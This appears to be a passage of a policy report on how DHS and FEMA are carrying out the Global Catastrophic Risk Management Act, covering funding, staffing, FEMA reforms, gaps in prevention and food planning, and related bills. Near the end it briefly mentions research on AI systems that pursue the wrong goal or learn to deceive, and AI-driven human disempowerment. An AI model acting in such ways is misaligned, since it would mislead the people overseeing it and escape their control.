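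### The cost of a plan and the cost of supplies

There is no public sign that Congress has ever appropriated money specifically for the Act. DHS can still fund a small project from a larger account, and it paid for RAND's study.

The planning itself would be cheap. If FEMA assigned ten people to the annex for three years, about as long as it took to merge the response and recovery plans, and each cost $200,000 a year with overhead, the total would be $6 million. In June 2025 President Trump asked Congress for a record $26.5 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund (Frank 2025, *Trump seeks record-high FEMA funding after vowing to cut agency*). The annex would cost about 0.02 percent of that amount, though FEMA can't spend the fund freely.

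Carrying out the strategy would take far more money than writing it. To feed ten million people for thirty days, FEMA would need about 593 million more meals than it has. At an assumed $10 each, those meals would cost $5.9 billion, more than a fifth of the disaster fund request, not including water, storage or trucks. The lack of an appropriation is therefore a poor reason not to write the annex, but it could easily keep a finished annex from having any effect.

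Some existing programs could cover parts of the strategy. For fiscal year 2025, FEMA's Administrator requested $46.9 million for the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, $8 million more than before (Criswell, 2024). DHS could use that system for the Act's readiness alerts instead of building a new one. In 2026 FEMA offered states and communities $1 billion in grants for protection against fires, floods, earthquakes and hurricanes. A backup generator at a waterworks might qualify if it protected against one of those hazards, and it would be just as useful after a nuclear attack.

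The Act gives DHS a way to ask for more resources or authority. The U.S. Code requires the risk report to explain how "additional resources, programs, or authorities" could overcome the limits on the assessment. If DHS lacked the money to comply, it could have told Congress so in the first report, due in December 2023.

Even FEMA's ordinary funding has been unreliable. In late May, FEMA (2026) announced that its training centers were resuming in-person courses after a 76-day lapse in appropriations. Such a lapse makes it harder to prepare people for the Act's exercise, and work with no deadline is easy to postpone further once funding resumes.

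### No office in charge

The Act assigns its duties to the Secretary and the Administrator but names no office beneath them, and neither DHS nor FEMA has publicly identified one. Existing offices could plausibly handle the individual tasks. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate sponsored the RAND study with FEMA, FEMA's planners write the annexes, and its exercise staff could run the test. But nobody appears to be responsible for making sure the planners read the assessment or for finding out why the annex is late. The Secretary could assign that job to a named official now, at almost no cost.

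FEMA's preparations for the year 2000 show what a clear assignment can achieve. Engineers feared that computers would misread the date and fail, possibly in many places at once. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate the federal effort, and FEMA chaired its working group on emergency services. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA's tasks included getting emergency services ready for "catastrophic failures of systems at the State or local government level", preparing a special supplement to the federal response plan, and making sure that the facilities agencies needed for a response would keep working.

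That is close to what Congress ordered in 2022, and FEMA had less than two years to do it. FEMA also had a fixed deadline and the support of a White House council. The Act's planners have neither, because Congress removed the strategy's deadline and the interagency committee from the bill before passing it.

### FEMA's role without a disaster declaration

Several of the six threats could begin before the President made any declaration under the Stafford Act. For example, a new disease might be spreading abroad, astronomers might have found an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, or two distant countries might have fought a nuclear war whose smoke had not yet reached American farms.

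For incidents outside the Stafford Act, the President can name a lead federal agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one. President Barack Obama set out this procedure in a 2016 directive because responsibilities for such incidents were often unclear. If the lead agency isn't FEMA, FEMA can lend it staff and expertise in running large operations, and the lead agency reimburses FEMA. FEMA may limit this help so that it can still do the work that statutes require of it.

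The Secretary of Homeland Security has a broader role. Under a directive from President George W. Bush, the Secretary must coordinate the federal response to a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency when any one of four conditions holds:

- another federal agency asks for help
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for help
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved
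- the President orders it

The third condition is the most useful for the Act because almost any catastrophe would involve several agencies, so the Secretary could start coordinating without a request from any state. But coordination doesn't provide money or supplies, and aid under the Stafford Act still depends on a declaration.

More than a thousand people died across a dozen states in the heat wave and drought of 1980. President Jimmy Carter refused Missouri's request for a major disaster declaration but told FEMA's director to coordinate federal help. Other agencies provided the money. An antipoverty agency helped pay for fans, air conditioners and electricity bills, and the Department of Agriculture supported farmers. A food shortage caused by a distant eruption or war might look similar at first, with damage building up over months and no single place to send rescuers. The Department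 of Agriculture would again be essential, though Congress left it off the list of federal partners.

### Who would lead

In a pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services would probably lead at first. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the department and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled the medical side, while President Obama appointed a FEMA coordinator in Dallas, where doctors had found the first US case. FEMA also led planning for the disease's possible spread through Mexico or Central America. In 2020, COVID-19 required far more than medical expertise, and the government called on FEMA to manage the federal response.

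COVID-19 was the first disaster for which a President declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act without waiting for governors' requests. A future President could do the same if governors were unable to ask for help, although the aid would be more limited than after a major disaster declaration.

The law is clearer about a nuclear attack, because an explosion of any cause can be a major disaster, and FEMA leads the federal response once the President declares one. At the same time, the FBI would investigate if the attack was terrorism, and the military would deal with the attacker if a foreign government was responsible. FEMA would have to move food and people through areas where the FBI or the military also wanted control of roads, airspace and communications.

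The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are a warning about unclear authority. Only a few buildings were contaminated, and phones and electricity were working, but there was still confusion over who was in charge. When Senator Barbara Mikulski asked at a hearing who was in charge of the decontamination, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency named the Office of Homeland Security as overall coordinator but said local officials were in charge on site. At the Senate, the Capitol Police worked for the first couple of days without a proper command structure, and their board then hired an outside consultant to run the operation. FEMA gave technical advice but had no formal authority to coordinate.

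For an asteroid, the lead agency would depend on the stage of the threat. NASA would track the object and advise on whether anyone could deflect it. FEMA would be the natural agency to organize an evacuation, but it would not automatically lead before the impact. The President could put it in charge early by declaring an emergency, because the Stafford Act allows such declarations to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". After an impact, a major disaster declaration would give FEMA the lead on relief.

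The annex must already describe which legal authorities the government should use, so planners could also use it to name in advance a lead agency for each stage of each threat, and a substitute in case that agency could not function.

### Staff and leadership since January 2025

On 1 June 2025 FEMA began the hurricane season with 12 percent of its incident management workforce available for new disasters, according to GAO figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. It had 710 open emergency and major disaster declarations, up from 495 in July 2022, and was supporting 91 of them in the field. Staff already working on a disaster also count as unavailable, so the 12 percent does not measure how many people had left.

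FEMA did lose staff, however. The administration offered early retirement and deferred resignation across the government and froze civilian hiring. GAO found that the senior leaders who had recently left generally had experience with complicated disasters. In 2025, DHS also lent FEMA employees to Immigration and Customs Enforcement to help with its hiring. In 2026, Secretary Mullin defended a smaller FEMA after a judge challenged a 50 percent staffing cut.

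FEMA's staff were under strain before the cuts. In its budget request for fiscal year 2025, written under President Biden, DHS warned that seven years of exceptional disaster activity threatened to cause burnout and the loss of experts. The cuts therefore don't fully explain the staff shortage, but they came when FEMA had little spare capacity.

These losses probably hurt the annex more than any other duty under the Act. A contractor can write a risk assessment, as RAND did, but deciding how to supply a city whose state government has collapsed takes people who know how federal supplies move. The leaders who left were the most likely to know this. The exercise suffers too, because FEMA also sends the people who would run it to hurricanes.

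There are signs that FEMA is rebuilding. In the months before the 2026 hurricane season, more than 270 members of its rapid response teams and 18 of its coordinating officers took advanced courses with realistic large-scale scenarios. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, described FEMA as rebuilding after a year of upheaval, though states still didn't know what support to expect.

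FEMA's leadership has also become more stable. David Richardson, who led the agency for part of 2025 and worked to eliminate it, says the administration has given up that goal (Hersher, 2026, *He tried to eliminate FEMA*). Cameron Hamilton arrived on 10 August 2026 as the first permanent Administrator of Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). Before that, temporary heads had held the Administrator's duties under the Act for more than eighteen months, and they had little reason to start a project that would take years. Hamilton has a better chance of finishing such a project, if he wants to.

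### The Review Council and the new definition

Trump created the FEMA Review Council by executive order in January 2025. In the order, he complained of political bias in FEMA and of staff and resources diverted to "missions beyond its scope and authority", according to Mears (2026) in *Reimagining Disaster Response in the Age of Chaotic Austerity*. The second complaint could hurt the Act if officials applied it to planning for global catastrophe. They would be mistaken, because Congress assigned that work to FEMA by law. Lending FEMA employees to an immigration agency is a much better example of work outside FEMA's scope.

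The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, after about a year of meetings. Its recommendations to the President focus on having state, local, tribal and territorial governments take control of disaster management and recovery. The Congressional Research Service expects adopting them to significantly alter FEMA's disaster aid and mitigation grants. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reports on an analysis that found survivors would have less access to aid, and states and localities would carry more of the burden.

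The council's approach could help promote local readiness, which is one part of the Act. It could hinder planning for basic needs, because a FEMA organized around supporting state-run responses would have less practice at acting without a state. Smaller mitigation grants would leave fewer waterworks with generators, but simpler grants might get the generators installed sooner.

In late September 2026, Hamilton issued a memorandum redefining emergency management. Gardner quotes him as defining it, effective immediately, as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property, and continuity of operations". The definition Congress adopted in 2006 is much wider, covering all activities needed to build the capability to prepare for, protect against, respond to, recover from or mitigate actual or threatened disasters.

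A memorandum can't amend a statute, so the Act's duties are unchanged, but the memorandum can change what employees work on. The annex consists mostly of preparations made years before an emergency: stocks, agreements, generators and public information. A manager who took the new definition literally could give all of these low priority. But the definition centers on coordination, which the Act requires for the risk assessment. Its mention of continuity of operations could also justify studying whether federal agencies would survive a catastrophe, which the Act no longer requires.

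### The bill to make FEMA independent

The Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025 (FEMA Act) would take FEMA out of DHS and give it cabinet rank. At a hearing in July 2026, supporters testified that the bill would make it easier for survivors and local governments to get aid (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

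Cabinet rank for the FEMA Administrator would help most with coordination. The Act lets the Secretary convene other departments but not command them, and the Administrator, who ranks below their heads, has even less influence. FEMA had cabinet rank under Clinton, and its director's closeness to the President helped it get work done across agencies. The President can already bring the Administrator into the cabinet when a disaster strikes, but the work the Act requires has to be done beforehand.

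The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the lead on the risk report, the annex and the recommendations. If FEMA became independent of the department and these duties stayed with the Secretary, the Secretary would have to produce a disaster plan without controlling the agency that writes such plans. Congress could avoid this by transferring the duties to the FEMA Administrator in the bill that makes the agency independent. The same bill could restore a deadline for the annex.

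The bill would also strengthen oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* describes provisions that would have GAO study eleven aspects of disaster policy and require the President to give governors detailed reasons for approving or denying a major disaster declaration. Congress could add a twelfth study, on compliance with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. That would probably help the Act more than any of the other oversight provisions, because GAO could ask DHS directly for the missing annex and report.

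### The loss of USAID and other strains on the partners

The near-closure of USAID affects both the risk assessment and the annex. The agency could have contributed knowledge of outbreaks, famines and weak governments abroad to the assessment. It was also one of the agencies that handled offers of foreign aid, which bears on the annex. It had worked with FEMA on this kind of problem before, joining the 2014 planning for the possible spread of Ebola through Central America and helping to lead the distribution of public safety information.

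The State Department, which took over some of USAID's functions, can negotiate relief agreements with allies at least as well as USAID could. It is less clear whether the department kept enough people who know how to ship food and medicine into a disaster, and the Secretary should find out before relying on it for that part of the annex.

The hiring freeze and the departures reached well beyond FEMA. Most partner agencies can probably still send someone to a meeting, but the Act calls for senior designees. An agency that has lost experienced staff may send someone who lacks both the relevant expertise and the authority to make commitments on its behalf.

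### Shifting responsibility to the states

On 20 October 2026, Hamilton told state officials to build up their financial reserves and emergency capabilities so they could handle most disasters without federal help. Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) relayed the news from Politico. The administration argues that FEMA has strayed from its mission and that local officials know best how to spend disaster money.

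FEMA's workload gives this argument some force. An agency with 710 open declarations has little time to plan for a catastrophe. If states paid for and managed more of their own storms and floods, FEMA could concentrate on the disasters the Act is about, which no state can handle. Hamilton's message was about "most disasters", so it allows for this division of labor. But the arrangement works only if FEMA keeps the staff this frees up and assigns them to prepare for catastrophes. If the administration cuts those jobs instead, states will take on more work and FEMA will be no better prepared.

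Critics doubt that states and towns can take on the work. *Modernizing FEMA* (2025), from the US council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, warned the Review Council against restructuring FEMA "into ineffectiveness" and described a hidden crisis of local capacity. Mears calls the new policy "chaotic austerity" because federal money has become scarcer, slower and harder to predict. In the twenty years after Hurricane Katrina, state, local, tribal and territorial governments received more than $300 billion in federal recovery money. Common Dreams reported anger that Hamilton's message came during hurricane season and ahead of a historic El Niño.

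The critics are right that instructing states to prepare is not enough to make them ready, and that uncertainty about federal aid makes it harder for a state to know how much to save. But much of their case concerns money for rebuilding. Restoring the old grants would strengthen towns before a catastrophe, but FEMA would still need to know how to deliver water to a state whose government had stopped responding.

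The Act's assumption about state governments shows the limits of both positions. If a catastrophe disabled one state and spared its neighbors, stronger states could help by sending crews and supplies, but if it disabled most states, the reserves Hamilton wants would be of little use. Money in a state account can't buy food when the payment system is down, and trained state employees can't distribute food if they are sick, cut off or looking after their own families. The federal government would then have to act directly or leave people without help.

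The administration could pursue its policy and still comply with the Act by setting a clear point at which responsibility returns to FEMA. A rule that FEMA automatically ships supplies to any state it can't contact would do this, as long as FEMA kept enough staff and stock for the shipments and practiced them. Without such a rule, the more FEMA hands ordinary disasters to the states, the less experience it will have when a state can't respond.

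## What the Act leaves out and proposals to extend it

DHS and FEMA could carry out every duty in the Act and still leave much of the problem unaddressed. The Act doesn't require anyone to prevent a catastrophe or to help people in other countries. It defines existential risk more narrowly than many scholars do, and it creates no permanent body to continue the work. No later bill appears to propose amending the Act itself, although a few would fill some of these gaps in other ways.

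### Prevention

Some supporters thought the Act did cover prevention. In 2022 the Federation of American Scientists argued that preventing catastrophes requires mitigation and preparedness across the whole government, and that the bill would supply what was missing. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries, wrote that the law requires action on prevention as well as preparation and resilience.

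The text doesn't support this. Under the U.S. Code, the risk report must explain the key factors that affect how likely each threat is, so DHS has to study causes. But the legislation it recommends in that report only has to support the "evaluation and assessment" of the risk, and the recommendations under section 7307 concern the civilian strategy. If DHS found that stricter laboratory rules would halve the risk of an engineered pandemic, it could tell Congress but wouldn't have to.

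The word "mitigation" may explain some of the confusion. Emergency managers use it for work that reduces the damage a disaster does, such as raising houses above flood level. In an article for Breaking Defense (2022), former national security officials urged Congress to pass the bill so that the government would develop "practical mitigation steps" for a wider range of threats. A reader from outside the field could easily think those steps include stopping a war.

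The usual defense of the Act is that other agencies already handle prevention and know far more about it than FEMA. The options Willis and colleagues list for making each threat less likely support this defense. The last column of the table shows who would have to do most of the work.

| Threat | Ways to make it less likely | Who would mainly act |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Build safe and secure systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | AI companies, Congress, Commerce |
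| Asteroids and comets | Detect objects early and deflect or break them up | NASA |
| Nuclear war | Reduce tensions; cut the number and power of weapons | The President, State, Defense, Energy |
| Climate change | Slow the buildup of greenhouse gases | Congress, Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Pandemics | Limit the activities that start outbreaks; vaccinate against the likeliest diseases | Health and Human Services |
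| Supervolcanoes | No credible option | Nobody |

FEMA controls none of this, and ordering it to prevent nuclear war would achieve nothing. But the defense assumes that an agency is responsible for every preventive measure. The Act doesn't require anyone to check this, or to assess whether the next billion dollars would do more good spent on vaccines or on asteroid detection. A general duty to prevent catastrophes would probably be too vague to enforce. Congress could instead require the risk report to name the most promising preventive measures for each threat, the agency responsible for each measure, and any measure that no agency is working on.

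### People outside the United States

The strategy must provide for the "civilian population of the United States" affected by disasters in the United States. This leaves out foreigners abroad and Americans who live overseas.

The clause on allied nations does little to widen the strategy. It calls for partnerships "for the provision of relief services and goods" without specifying who would receive the relief. A later paragraph shows that the relief is meant for the United States, because it requires the agreements to improve "the readiness of the United States". The clause also covers only allies, which excludes Russia and China, two of the governments whose cooperation on nuclear war matters most.

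International coordination also has gaps. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, a December 2025 report by the Global Challenges Foundation found that countries coordinate their response to asteroid threats but lack comparable arrangements for other dangers. The report also covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decisions.

The Act's domestic focus is defensible because FEMA is a domestic agency and the State Department negotiates treaties. Other countries can also protect their own people, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws. Separate national plans work well enough for shelters and warnings but badly for goods that countries buy from one another, because ten plans could all depend on the same imported grain. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring the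 planners to work out which imports would still arrive in a global shortage and what the United States would do about its own exports.

### What the definition of existential risk excludes

The Act's definition of existential risk covers only extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work prompted much of the academic research on existential risk, defines it as the risk of an outcome that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His definition and Toby Ord's similar one also include a collapse from which the survivors never recover and a world under permanent totalitarian rule.

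| Outcome | Under the Act | Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Existential | Existential |
| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Global catastrophe | Existential |
| An oppressive regime rules the world forever | Global catastrophe, if it counts as harm to civilization | Existential |
| Civilization collapses but recovers after centuries | Global catastrophe | Not existential |
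| A regional genocide destroys a whole people | Neither | Not existential |

Whether a permanent collapse counts as an existential risk or a global catastrophic one is mostly a matter of labels, since the risk report must cover both. A collapse could also count as existential under the Act if it led to extinction later. Willis and colleagues point out that the survivors might be unable to stop an asteroid, or might be left with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

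Drawing the line at extinction also makes practical sense, because nobody can be sure in advance whether a collapsed civilization will recover, and people disagree about what humanity's "potential" is. Even extinction is less clear than it looks, since philosophers disagree about whether humanity would survive if people uploaded their minds to computers.

Permanent tyranny fits the Act much less well. A world dictatorship might keep the power on and feed everyone, so the planners' list of basic needs would miss most of the harm. There is a persuasive case for leaving tyranny out of the civilian strategy, because stored food is no defense against it and a security department should not be deciding which governments threaten humanity's future. The case for leaving it out of the risk assessment is weaker, since experts can study how AI or surveillance might make a dictatorship permanent without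 DHS taking charge of anything. Willis and colleagues took a step toward this by counting the loss of human capabilities as a consequence in its own right.

The definition also affects how officials can use published estimates. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe in his broad sense, so if DHS reported them as estimates of extinction, it would overstate the risk as Congress defined it. The simplest remedy is to keep the definition and require a separate estimate for permanent collapse.

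### A permanent owner

Boyd and Wilson (2021) concluded that a New Zealand body to govern the reduction of global catastrophic risks should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable.

The Act does best on coordination, which it requires, and on anticipation, because the experts must look thirty years ahead. It does poorly on the rest. The Secretary is a political appointee and can withhold the results from the public, the risk report follows a fixed ten-year cycle, and no named office is accountable for delays. The 2022 bill's interagency committee would have been more central, and its public reports would have made the work more transparent. The interagency committee would not have been apolitical, though, because the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wanted a senior representative of the President to be one of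 the two chairs.

A committee of cabinet secretaries risks adding meetings without adding expertise, because the secretaries have little time for unlikely events and the volcanologists and weapons specialists would stay where they are. A small permanent staff would be less prone to this problem.

Pielke sorts catastrophes into the familiar, such as earthquakes; the emergent, such as epidemics and financial meltdowns in a closely connected world; and the extraordinary, such as an asteroid impact or a massive solar storm. He argues that familiar catastrophes get too much of the attention and expertise. FEMA is especially prone to this because it deals with hurricanes every year. Staff who could not be sent to hurricanes would have time for emergent and extraordinary catastrophes.

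### Food without enough sunlight

A nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption could cause a food shortage that lasts for years, and DHS could comply with the Act without planning for such a shortage.

Smoke and volcanic sulfur both dim the sun, so they damage harvests in similar ways. The soot in smoke also heats the air around it, which carries it higher into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because no rain washes it out. With less light and warmth, crops ripen more slowly, and an early frost may kill them before harvest. Less water evaporates from the cooler oceans, so many regions also get less rain. A few degrees of cooling can therefore ruin a crop even if most days are warm enough for it to grow.

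The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the crop losses in a 2022 paper in Nature Food. With 5 million metric tons of soot in the stratosphere, the main crops would provide about 7 percent fewer calories worldwide over the first five years. With 47 million tons, the loss could reach 50 percent. With 150 million tons, it would be about 90 percent after three or four years, and more than 5 billion people could die if countries stopped trading food.

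In the case Willis and colleagues examined, the total could range from less than 10 million tons to almost 165 million. This range is almost as wide as the range of disputed scientific estimates for soot. The low figure would mean high prices and hunger in poor countries, and the high figure would mean famine nearly everywhere.

A rough calculation shows what these losses could mean for the United States. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, or about 0.6 kg of corn, so feeding 340 million people on corn alone would take about 75 million tons a year. A normal American corn harvest is roughly 400 million tons, most of which goes to animal feed and fuel ethanol. The table applies the global losses to that harvest and adds the 95 percent loss that a supereruption in the central United States could cause.

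| Loss | Corn left | How long it would feed the country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 million tons | 5.4 years |
| 7% | 372 million tons | 5 years |
| 50% | 200 million tons | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 40 million tons | 6.5 months |
| 95% | 20 million tons | 3 months |

The war figures are probably too optimistic, because northern farming regions would cool more than the global average. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out wheat, livestock and stored grain. The table also measures only calories, and nobody could stay healthy for long on corn alone.

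Even with half the harvest gone, the country would have enough calories if people ate the corn instead of feeding it to livestock. Redirecting the corn in time would be harder. American livestock eat roughly 150 million tons of it a year, twice what people would need, so each week of delay would use up two weeks of food. With a loss of 90 percent or more, redirecting corn would only feed people while the country looked for other food.

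A plan for such a shortage would need at least:

- a forecast of the next harvests, within weeks of the war or eruption, and a named official to act on it
- an up-to-date count of grain, feed and livestock, because stocks are lowest just before the harvest
- legal authority to move corn from feedlots and ethanol plants to mills, and to ration it
- a schedule for slaughtering animals and preserving the meat before the feed runs out
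- seed and advice for farmers switching to hardier crops, such as potatoes and barley, or planting farther south
- factories that could start making food without sunlight, such as protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas
- agreements with other countries to keep trading food

DHS could put all of this in the annex now, since food is a basic need and the strategy must cover the supply of critical goods. But the planning assumptions cover broken infrastructure and a lack of help, not failed harvests, so planners could reasonably address only how to store and transport food. Willis and colleagues offer them little more, listing food stockpiles as a measure for nuclear war and "replacement resources to sustain populations" for supervolcanoes.

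Congress could close this gap by adding an assumption that at least two harvests in a row fail. It should also make the Department of Agriculture a federal partner, because FEMA has little experience with feedlots, seed or crop forecasts.

### Bills since 2023

The FEMA Act of 2025, which would make FEMA independent, is the bill with the best chance of changing who does this work. Its leading supporters are Representatives Sam Graves, a Missouri Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure approved it in September 2025, according to *FEMA Reform Proposal Signals Major Shift in Disaster Policy*, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, which supports the bill. The full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, Davidson (2026) reported in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*.

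The bill, as posted on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, would have FEMA lead the country's efforts on natural and man-made disasters, "including catastrophic incidents". FEMA's mission has contained that phrase since the 2006 law passed after Hurricane Katrina. The bill would also keep FEMA's mission limited to preparedness, response, recovery and mitigation within the United States, so by itself it would do nothing about prevention or people abroad. It is useful to the Act mainly because members could attach amendments to it.

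Two other bills deal with AI. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced one of them, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. Its main provision would have created an office to test the most advanced models for extreme risks before release, according to MacKenzie's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

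Such an office would do some of the preventive work that the 2022 law leaves out, though for only one of the six threats. It might also catch some dangers too late, since a powerful model can cause harm inside the company that built it before its release.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, but there is no sign that it has become law. Sherman is concerned about AI developing its own ambitions and objectives, rather than about people misusing it. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, published by his office, says that "virtually no research" addresses this danger. That is an exaggeration, since the 2024 assessment cites research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goal or learn to deceive. But the proposal could fill a gap in that assessment, which lists human disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI but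 found little evidence for judging how likely it is.

### Which amendments would help most

Requiring publication would be the least expensive change. Congress could restore the 2022 bill's rule that the risk report be unclassified, with a classified version where necessary, and order DHS to post the report online. Publication would show whether the report exists and let outside scientists correct its mistakes. Publishing the strategy would help even more, because towns and households need to see it before they can follow it.

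The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) recommends that the government track a few early-warning indicators for AI, such as how long systems can work on their own, and tie them to decision points. If an indicator passed a set level, officials would have to reconsider their policy without waiting for the next report. For threats that change quickly, this is a better idea than just requiring more frequent reports, which would keep the assessment current but might only produce more documents. The same approach could work for nuclear arsenals or the cost of making a virus. Officials would have to agree on the levels beforehand, or they could argue about each new measurement until it was out of date.

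The Federation also recommends preparing for AI failures through incident reporting, crisis response and backup systems, and taking measures to make those failures less likely. These recommendations would give DHS a starting point for the part of the AI problem for which the 2024 assessment listed no response.

Planning costs little, so dedicated money would matter more for supplies. At an assumed $200 a ton, enough corn to feed the country for a year would cost about $15 billion before storage, less than three times the estimate for thirty days of ready-made meals for ten million people. But buying nearly a fifth of a harvest at once would raise food prices around the world, so the government would have to build the reserve over several years. A plan to redirect animal feed would cost much less and should come first.

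A permanent office would probably do the most good if Congress gave it a small budget, a director with a fixed term and the power to require information from other departments. Without that power, it would have the same trouble as DHS in getting their help. The office could write the updates, watch the indicators and find preventive measures that no agency has taken on. It should leave the civilian strategy to FEMA, which would have to carry it out and is more likely to use a plan its own staff wrote.
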